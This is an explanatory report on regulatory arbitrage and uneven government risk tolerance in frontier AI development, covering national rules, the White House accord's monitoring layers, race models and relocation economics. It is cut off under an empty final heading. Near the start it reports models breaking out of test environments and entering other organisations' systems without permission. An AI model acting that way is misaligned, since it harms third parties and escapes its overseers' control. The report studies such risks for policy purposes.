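# Regulatory arbitrage and uneven risk tolerance between governments in advanced AI development

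## What regulatory arbitrage is, and why governments accept different AI risks

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of placing an activity in a country because its rules are looser, while still selling or using the results elsewhere. The term comes from finance, where banks have long booked business wherever capital rules were loosest. In artificial intelligence, the concern is with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do this work, and they need enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models. Governments disagree about how much risk these companies should be allowed to take. This disagreement matters internationally because software crosses borders easily, so an accident in one country can do damage in others, and the developer's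 country need not pay for that cross-border harm.

The accidents reported so far have been small. By September 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These incidents all happened during testing, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a product might not have helped.

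Regulatory arbitrage is defined partly by motive. A company that trains a model abroad because electricity is cheap there is not engaging in regulatory arbitrage, even if the local rules are looser. The practice is hard to prove because companies rarely announce that they moved to avoid a regulator, and a relocation alone is weak evidence when power prices, taxes, visas and subsidies also differ between countries.

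### What can move, and what each move escapes

An AI company can "leave" a country by moving its headquarters, its staff, its training runs or its sales. It can move any of these and keep the rest where they are.

Moving a company's headquarters changes which country's company law applies and which courts can most easily give orders to its directors. It also frees the company from duties that the old country imposes on firms incorporated there. The company still needs any permits required for a data centre in the old country, and consumer law still applies wherever it has customers.

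Staff matter because much of a developer's ability depends on a few hundred researchers. If they move to another country, investigators in the old one can no longer easily summon them, and its whistleblower protections may stop applying to them. But a researcher in one country can start a training run on machines in another, so where the staff work is weak evidence of where the computing happens.

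A training run is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. If a government requires notice of every large training run inside its borders, a developer can avoid the requirement by renting chips in a neighboring country. If the requirement instead applied to every company headquartered in the country, wherever it trains, the developer would also have to move its headquarters to avoid it.

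A market-access rule applies to any company selling in a country, wherever it is based, and a company can avoid the rule only by not selling there. The European Union's AI Act works largely in this way. Leaving a market to avoid such a rule means losing revenue, whereas regulatory arbitrage lets a company avoid a rule and keep its customers. Open-weight models complicate this because anyone can download and run them, so a model will still reach countries where its developer chooses not to do business.

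So whether a move avoids a rule depends on what the rule applies to. Moving the work also does not distance anyone from the danger, because a model that breaks out of a test environment in one country can reach computers in another just as quickly as from the original site.

### A simple test for risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is the chance of serious harm that a government will accept in return for a given gain. A simple test makes this exact. Call the value of a successful project G, the worldwide loss from a disaster L, the chance of disaster p, and the share of the loss that the government counts s. The government approves the project if

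(1 − p) × G > p × s × L

The left side is the gain times the chance of success. The right side is the chance of disaster times the part of the loss that the government cares about. Rearranging gives the highest chance of disaster that the government will accept, which is its risk tolerance:

p < G ÷ (G + s × L)

In an example with made-up numbers, a project offers a gain of 10 but has a 1% chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000 for the world.

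| Government | Expected gain | Expected loss it counts | Decision | Highest chance it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the whole loss | 9.9 | 10 | Refuses | 0.99% |
| Counts a fifth of the loss | 9.9 | 2 | Approves | 4.8% |
| Counts the whole loss, but puts the chance at 0.1% | 9.99 | 1 | Approves | 0.99% |
| Counts the whole loss, but values the gain at 20 | 19.8 | 10 | Approves | 2.0% |

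Three governments approve a project that another refuses, each for a different reason. The government that puts the chance at 0.1% has the same risk tolerance as the one that refuses. They disagree about a fact, and better evidence, such as shared test results, could in principle bring them to agree. The government that values the gain at 20 may accept every number in the safety assessment and still approve the project because it wants the technology more. The government that counts only a fifth of the loss leaves out most of the people who would be hurt. More evidence about the danger to foreigners will do little to change its decision, and someone would have to make it bear some of their losses.

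The government that refuses does so by a narrow margin. If it estimated the chance of disaster at 0.9% instead of 1%, the expected gain would be 9.91 against an expected loss of 9, and it would approve. No existing method estimates the chance of an AI disaster to a tenth of a percentage point, so two governments with identical values and honest advisers could easily reach opposite decisions.

A government's decision about risk is distorted when its country receives a larger share of the gain than of the loss. A small country would bear little of a worldwide loss, but that alone doesn't make its government more tolerant of risk. Suppose a country would suffer a thousandth of the loss and its government counts only that share. If the country kept the entire gain of 10, the government would accept a chance of the loss of about 91%. If the country also received only a thousandth of the gain,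 the government would accept 0.99%, the same as a government counting everything. A country that hosts a developer with customers all over the world receives a larger share of the gain than of the loss, and it can be a large country as easily as a small one.

The test treats a loss of 1,000 as a hundred times worse than a loss of 10, but many people would give extra weight to a loss from which there is no recovery. It also assumes that refusing removes the danger. If a rival country will run much the same project anyway, p should include only the chance of disaster that one's own project adds, which may be much smaller than the total.

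Governments do not publish their values of p, G and s. A permissive rule may reflect a low estimate of the danger, a high estimate of the benefit or indifference to foreigners, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. France's motives are easier to infer than most. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models and about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the French company Mistral raised 105 million euros. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. France now visibly had something to gain, and it is hard to see what it could have learned in those months to make the technology look safer.

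Competition between states also pushes governments to accept more risk. Kraus lists rivalry with China among the main causes of the American shift towards speed, along with pressure from industry and AI's growing record of useful results. NATO came unusually close to stating a risk tolerance outright when it argued, in the summary of its 2025 plan for adopting new technology, that "some acquisition and procedural risks need to be an inherent part of innovation". That statement concerns military purchasing, not the training of frontier models.

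### National rules in December 2026

The United States, China and the EU are taking sharply different approaches, according to Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (October 2026). Because a single scale from lax to strict hides most of the difference, the table separates what developers must do from what they may choose to do, and shows whether each rule covers building a model or only releasing it. The United Arab Emirates represents the Gulf states.

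| Place | Binding | Voluntary | Development or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal testing or licensing duty for frontier models; some state laws | Government access before release; the White House accord | The accord covers training too; the access scheme concerns release |
| European Union | AI Act duties on general-purpose models | A code of practice for meeting those duties | Both, for models that reach the EU market |
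| China | Registration and security assessment of public services | A national safety framework | Chiefly release |
| United Kingdom | General law, with AI legislation delayed as of 2025 | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Either, if the company agrees |
| United Arab Emirates | General law | A national charter; controls run by companies | The charter touches both, without force |

**United States.** Federal policy has changed direction twice in under two years. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a new, voluntary review, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes as a full circle. Companies may give the government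 access to a frontier model for 30 days before its public release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats, according to Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. The review framework applies to closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. It does not cover open models once they are released, and the White House does not plan to publish the text, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

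The White House accord goes further into the laboratory. Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that it asks for:

- monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour during training as well as deployment
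- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

On paper this is a fairly broad development rule, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text had no penalties or timetable when the companies signed, and that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although their leaders attended the same lunch.

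Deadlines followed on December 3. Each signatory is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board review by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if no outsider has finished assessing its controls.

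Most of the binding rules on American developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law applies even before a model is released. Kraus notes that in 2025 Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them.

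**European Union.** The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must provide documentation and a summary of the training material. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, even if training is still under way. These rules largely do not apply to a model that a company never places on the EU market, even if training it is dangerous.

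The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which have sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or running safety components in machinery. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The delay is a concession to industry, but it did not lift the duties on the makers of frontier models, so it is poor evidence that Europe has become more tolerant of danger in frontier development. The Commission's withdrawal in 2025 of a proposed directive on liability for AI, which Kraus records, is better evidence, because liability is one way to make a developer pay for the harm it causes.

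**China.** Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion article, argues that China already has the extensive framework that American executives have been asking for. This is a fair description of the rules for services offered to the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of the concern is about the models' output, including political content. The same measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control over AI systems, but it is only guidance. A Chinese laboratory therefore faces stricter national rules than an American one when it launches a chatbot, but may face fewer in the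 months before.

The United Kingdom hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and created a public institute to test frontier models, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees, and developers have no general duty to give it access. Britain has a good deal of expertise about the danger but little power to act on what the institute finds. Kraus, writing in August 2025, found ministers still delaying AI legislation while they published a plan for AI's economic opportunities.

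**United Arab Emirates.** The UAE issued a charter on the development and use of AI in 2024, a set of principles without penalties. The more detailed controls are internal to companies. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cites an assurance framework for compute at G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The consultancy helped design the system underlying that framework and asks readers to bear its interest in mind. The paper is about spreading American AI abroad while keeping adversaries from exploiting it. Controls for that purpose can strictly limit who uses a chip while barely addressing whether the model trained on it is safe.

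Binding duties on AI training are rare outside the EU's market and mostly concern paperwork and reporting, so a developer could easily find a country without them. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, is itself permissive, so it would be odd to picture arbitrage only as companies leaving the US for a small country with looser rules. The US government is not seeking international minimum standards either. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

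### Public attitudes to AI risk

On the whole, these differences do not follow public opinion. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Yet the United States has left frontier AI mostly to voluntary pledges, while South Korea has passed a national AI law, though Kraus says some commentators found it far friendlier to innovation than the EU's.

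Pew asked about AI in daily life, which includes jobs and misinformation as well as accidents involving frontier AI, and it did so before the hacking incidents of 2026. A later and more relevant American poll, conducted by Reuters and Ipsos in September 2026, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Within ten days of that poll, the president signed a pact without legal force and repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

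Part of the gap comes from the poll questions. Respondents can say a slowdown would be good without giving anything up, but a government that orders one has to answer for the lost investment and for whatever a rival does in the meantime. In the terms of the approval test, polls measure fairly well how large people think p is, but they are poor at measuring what people would give up to reduce it. People may also worry about AI but vote on prices or immigration, in which case a government can disregard the worry with little political risk.

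This leaves room for organised interests. MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, received some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave it 25 million dollars, The Straits Times reports. Mark Zuckerberg wrote and circulated the draft of the White House accord, which was to bind his own company, according to news reports that Stan collected. None of this proves that money bought the policy. The administration had favoured light regulation from its first day, and it values American dominance in AI for its own sake, which a worried member of the public may value much less.

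## The case that lax countries will attract risky AI development

Companies can choose where to train a model, and few governments impose binding duties on them when they do. People who fear regulatory arbitrage expect developers to take their riskiest work to the countries with the weakest rules. They also expect stricter governments to loosen their own rules to keep the industry. Tshilidzi Marwala makes this argument in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), comparing AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. A developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move its work somewhere with fewer restrictions rather than stop. If one country requires strict stress tests and another does not, developers that avoid the tests gain a competitive advantage.

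Marwala adds that large firms can afford lawyers and compliance specialists for dozens of legal systems, while small firms often cannot. Frontier developers are mostly large firms, so the companies building the most capable models are also the best able to exploit differences between countries.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, a Lawfare article, compares AI regulation with the fight against money laundering. He imagines a firm that wants to use a text generator without safeguards, which its home country forbids, to swing an election in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda could license an algorithm from an Irish firm, run it in a leased data centre in Brazil using data from a country with weak privacy laws, and send the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. An investigator would need help from five or six governments to piece the operation together.

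Nussbaum also points to shipping. Owners register enormous, easily tracked ships in Panama and Liberia to escape costly safety and labour rules, and he reasons that software should be even harder to hold to such rules. But a shipowner can change a ship's registration without rebuilding the ship, whereas a developer that moves a training run needs a suitable data centre in the new country. Nussbaum's election example also involves a fairly small model. He concedes that the most effective systems are large and expensive, and that their owners have a lot to lose from behaving irresponsibly. He expects such systems to become smaller and cheaper, so his argument is stronger for older models than for frontier AI.

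Opponents of regulation make a similar forecast. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must drop safety rules to compete. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* (2025) welcomes the prospect of countries becoming "flags of convenience" for AI, with low taxes and simple rules. This agreement between opposing camps is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company benefits when a government believes the company might leave, even if it would stay.

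### When a developer would move

A developer gains from moving if

compliance cost avoided > cost of moving + lost sales + cost of poorer access to chips and staff

The left side includes the costs of delay, tests and paperwork, but only those the developer would avoid by moving. Moving avoids none of the costs of a market-access rule unless the developer also gives up its customers in that market.

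Suppose a safety rule requires tests that cost $200 million and delay a release by six months, and each month of delay costs the developer $150 million. Complying then costs $1,100 million. The table compares this with invented costs of leaving, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Compliance cost avoided | Cost of moving | Lost sales | Poorer access to chips and staff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
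| Six-month delay | 1,100 | 500 | 300 | 600 | Stays |
| Nine-month delay | 1,550 | 500 | 300 | 600 | Moves |
| Six-month delay, and the host pays 400 towards the move | 1,100 | 100 | 300 | 600 | Moves |
| Six-month delay, but the rule covers all sellers | 0 | 500 | 300 | 600 | Stays |

Three more months of delay are enough to make the developer leave. In the original case, delay accounts for 900 million of the 1,100 million cost of complying, so a government could remove most of the reason to leave by completing the same tests faster. If the tests took one month, complying would cost 350 million.

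A host government can also change the result by making the move cheaper. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include this possibility in *AI regulation* (2025), which treats regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Companies can also leave the market. When the game includes several countries, a company can share some of its gains from arbitrage with a host country, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules loose. This may appeal to the host government because it would bear only a small share of a worldwide loss.

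Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules where security and economic independence are at stake, and to cooperate selectively where that benefits them. They do not predict that every country will end up with minimal rules. They also suggest that the permissive country may be the largest one. They think President Trump's January 2025 order removing earlier AI safety measures could encourage companies to move to the United States.

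Other recent work on AI regulation leaves relocation out. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which uses language models as players in a game about regulation, acknowledges that real companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules but leaves competition between regulators to future research. A model of regulation that omits relocation can show how a rule changes a developer's behaviour at home but will miss any work the rule drives abroad.

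Taxes, like safety rules, can give AI developers a reason to relocate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that if only some places tax data centres, mobile firms may change where they train and run their models. It also points out that a legal threshold based on a model's size encourages companies to restructure around the cutoff. A developer might therefore stay where it is and train a model just below the threshold, which would probably cost far less than relocating.

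The relocation condition depends on the host's rules staying loose. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and a permissive government may tighten its rules after an accident or an election. A cautious developer would therefore count only the years of light regulation it can rely on. The condition also depends on the home government letting the developer leave. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could easily block American companies from moving.

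A company can benefit from threatening to leave even when moving would hurt it. Governments do not know a developer's true costs, so they may soften a rule to keep a company that would have stayed anyway. Redwood Research says that AI companies have already tried using relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation. If such threats succeed, counting the companies that have moved will understate the effect of lax countries, because rules may weaken without any developer relocating.

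### How racing lowers safety

Competition can also make AI development more dangerous even if no developer moves to another country. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

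A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, and everyone receives 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Its chance of success would then be just under s − d, which is also the value of winning. If the runner-up holds back instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and holding back is worth s × (1 − e) to the runner-up. So the runner-up is tempted to cut its safety and overtake when

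s − d > s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to

s > d ÷ e

The leader can remove this temptation by lowering its own safety to d ÷ e, and it has no reason to go lower. If d ÷ e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

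Armstrong and colleagues' model has no governments, but the effect of a rule can be calculated from its payoffs. In the table, the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, and a hypothetical rule fixes safety at 0.9 for every developer it covers.

| Who the rule covers | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers | Leader | 10% | 0.90 |
| Only the leader | Runner-up | About 30% | 0.35 |
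| Neither | Leader | 60% | 0.40 |

When the rule covers only the leader, a runner-up in a lax country can win with a safety level just under 0.7. This gap in the rules triples the chance of disaster, from 10% to about 30%. That is still safer than having no rule, which counts against the common argument that a rule is pointless unless rivals adopt it too.

The leader, however, receives 0.35 under the one-sided rule and 0.40 without it, so it would gain by moving to the lax country if the move itself reduced its payoff by less than 0.05. The chance of disaster would then double to 60%. If the leader's government judges the outcome by the same payoffs, it has a reason to repeal the rule before the company leaves. A race to the bottom between governments could start this way, even though both sides would be exposed to the disaster.

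A lax country could also add danger by hosting another competitor. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the gap between the top two tends to shrink as more teams join. With two teams, the chance falls to 50% if neither knows anything about anyone's capability, including its own. Keeping progress secret could therefore reduce the danger, but it can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust that an agreement requires.

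These percentages are too high to be forecasts of real accidents, because they come from a model in which a team gives up one unit of speed for every unit of safety and the winner takes the whole prize. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that AI development may have no finish line, and notes that later entrants to a market can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. If arriving first brings little advantage, a developer has less reason to cut safety. An endless race would still put pressure on safety, though, because companies may hurry to stay ahead.

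*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments what is safe. A permissive country might therefore attract fewer developers than expected if many of them prefer to let others go first.

#### When a lagging state gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines rival states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. A state that is far behind generally waits, because cutting corners gives it little chance of winning, and so does a state that is only moderately hostile to its rival. The danger comes from a state that is highly hostile and fairly close behind, since it has a strong reason to cut corners and a realistic chance of winning. In that situation, the shared risk falls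 if the lagging state catches up.

This result suggests that a great power slightly behind in the race is more worrying than the small tax haven that Nussbaum's comparison brings to mind. Such a power doesn't need to attract foreign developers because it already has its own. A small state with loose rules and little AI capability has almost no chance of winning a race, however many safety precautions it skips. It would become dangerous in this way only if a capable developer moved there or a stronger state used it as a base.

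*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very frightening risk may not make everyone stop. If a catastrophe would harm every player equally no matter who causes it, a player comparing going first with letting a rival go first faces the same harm either way, so only the prize for winning affects the choice. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy despite an expected loss.

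*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for two firms that can each choose to pause. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible once their technology advances beyond what safety research can handle. Evenly matched firms may pause while they are slightly beyond this safe level, but race once they are far beyond it. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patience make pausing more likely, but under some conditions endless racing is still the only equilibrium.

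The two models differ mainly in whether a player thinks the race can be avoided. If someone is certain to race, the shared harm doesn't affect the choice over who goes first, but if one firm's pause can keep the other from racing, that harm becomes a reason to stop. Governments face the same uncertainty about each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that a country that holds back alone exposes itself to an advancing rival, but that the rival has the same fear, so both could gain from an agreement.

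These races can happen even when countries have the same rules. Two American companies under the same law can race each other, as can two states. A lax country makes a race more dangerous only if it lets a competitor take fewer safety precautions, adds a serious competitor, or makes a stricter government afraid to enforce its rules. Blaming arbitrage for an accident would require showing that the developer took risks it could not have taken at home.

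### When one permissive government is enough

A dangerous project can also go ahead because one government misjudges it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which any member can start a project that affects everyone. All want what is best for the group, but each makes some error in estimating the project's value. The member with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, even if everyone else refuses. The more members there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly overestimates the project's value.

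In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the whole world's temperature falls despite the other countries' refusal.

If each of N states has an independent chance p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is

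1 − (1 − p)^N

If five states each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead with a risky project, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. That chance is 19% with two states and 88% with twenty. The chance of an accident would be lower than these figures unless the project were certain to cause one.

The argument holds even if no government is reckless or selfish. If every state had the same risk tolerance and counted the whole world's losses, the one most optimistic about a project would still proceed. Differences in risk tolerance make the problem worse, because some governments will then approve projects even when they estimate the danger correctly. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that national laws cannot solve the problem, because even if everyone obeys their own country's laws, the country with the most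 favourable view of the project is the one most likely to allow it.

The 41% figure assumes that the five governments make mistakes independently, but they may read the same safety reports and hear from the same companies. If all their mistakes coincided, the chance that at least one went ahead would stay at 10%, although all five would then go ahead. The real figure is probably between 10% and 41%. Sharing more information could move it in either direction, because better evidence lowers each government's chance of error, but a mistake in a report that they all trust can mislead all of them.

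Governments can also correct for the problem once they understand it. A government about to act alone can treat the others' refusal as evidence that its own estimate of the action's value is too high. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four rational decision-makers whose errors are typically about 1 should each act only if they estimate the value to be at least about 1, instead of anything above 0. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that people mistakenly apply the curse to rational decision-makers. But this correction works poorly if a government thinks that others refuse for selfish or political reasons. A state trailing in an AI race could easily dismiss the leader's warnings as an attempt to protect its lead.

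*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that acting without general approval is often beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks and dissidents have brought about a good deal of progress. The mathematics supports part of this objection. If a project is good and each of five states has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing it, the chance that all five refuse is 0.001%. Having several independent governments is therefore excellent protection against too much caution, but it is a poor arrangement for a project whose failure could harm everyone and cannot be undone, because no government's later success would make up for the loss.

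The calculation depends more on the number of states than on any other assumption, and for frontier AI that number is small. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A government willing to approve a dangerous training run adds nothing to the risk if nobody could carry one out on its territory. If only two states can build frontier AI, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is 19% in the example, less than half the figure for five.

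That number could grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that smaller countries are acquiring AI chips quickly, and that advances in distributed training could let large runs continue on small, untracked groups of machines. People may also get around chip controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites earlier research predicting that people without access to advanced chips will smuggle them, use uncontrolled ones or rent computing power through the cloud.

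Relocation could increase N much faster. A country does not need its own frontier developer if an existing one can move there with its researchers and get enough chips and electricity. N would then count every government willing and able to host such a company. If developers cannot move, a lax government with no frontier industry has little to approve, and the danger depends mostly on what the US and Chinese governments choose.

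## The case that frontier AI development is hard to move

A country with lax rules can attract frontier AI work only if developers can move and would benefit from it. Sceptics doubt both. They argue that a frontier developer depends on chips, electricity and customers that it cannot take with it, that safety rules cost it too little to justify moving, and that the rules of a large market would still apply after the move. On this view, companies' warnings that they will leave are mainly a bargaining tactic, and a government that weakens its rules in response gains nothing.

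Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a broad version of this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers noticeably, and that arriving first makes a country more secure despite the precautions it skipped. The second matters most for relocation, because a developer has little reason to leave a country over rules that barely slow it.

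### The companies' warnings and Abiri's reply

Companies have warned several times that AI development could move abroad, but not always because of safety rules. OpenAI told the British government in a 2025 submission about copyright that developers choose where to train according to "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Anthropic told the US government that a shortage of electricity might force American developers to relocate overseas. Abiri also cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British industry group, in which 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation pointed to shortages of capital and talent, and founders who are considering a move may not go through with it.

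Abiri responds to the concern that regulators are slow by citing two cases in which approvals became faster. The US Food and Drug Administration's median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress introduced fees to pay for reviews and later reformed the process. A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. But both examples compare a slow procedure with a faster one, so neither shows what a company would save if it faced no procedure.

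Some of his other evidence is weaker. He presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, although it covered the market for digital assets. He also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Europe's shortage of large technology companies does not prove that strict rules drive firms away. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who mainly blames fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, a European government that repealed its AI rules would still face most of the obstacles to building large technology companies.

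Abiri argues that China's security assessments can cause real delay, contrary to the frequent claim by opponents of American safety rules that Chinese companies face none. He cites Baidu, which had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. But he also reports that Beijing dropped a proposed licensing requirement from the final rules, and that most leading Chinese models later cleared the filing process within weeks. The assessments and filings cover services offered to the public, so they are not evidence that China restrains the training of dangerous models.

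Abiri's point about short-lived leads is in tension with the rest of his argument. On one popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He concludes that nobody should trade safety for an advantage that lasts only months. But if leads are that short, a six-month review could use one up, so even a modest delay becomes a serious disadvantage. A country with loose rules could also soon have nearly the best models without attracting any foreign developers.

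### What safety rules cost

Wilson's *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety testing costs too little, compared with training, to slow innovation. Scott Alexander estimated these costs in a late 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost OpenAI $25 billion to $75 billion. Even at the low end of that range, in-house testing would add only 0.1% to the cost of training.

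People at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for demands that campaigners might make next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. He estimated that, after these costs, an American developer able to train a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

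Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that a company cannot separate safety work from everything else it does, so the rules slow the whole organisation. Alexander replied on Strange Loop Canon that his 1% figure already included this slowdown. Neither side has measured the effect. The 1% comes from informal conversations and depends heavily on the size of the training budget. One per cent of $25 billion is $250 million, but if a developer had to spend the same amount on a $2.5 billion run, the share would be 10%.

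Alexander's estimate was also for California's transparency law and a similar New York bill, which mostly require testing, disclosure and reporting. A rule that kept a finished model off the market would cost more. In the earlier hypothetical example, the six-month delay cost $900 million, or 3.6% of a $25 billion budget, not counting the cost of testing. A 1% cost is a poor reason to move abroad, but a government that wanted the power to stop a release could not assume the cost would be that low.

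Alexander and Abiri both think a country can adopt safety rules without putting itself at a serious disadvantage, but Alexander's reason is that America has a large lead in compute, equivalent to about one to two years. He also argues that chip exports matter far more than safety rules. By the projections he cites, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and about 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

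### What ties development to a place

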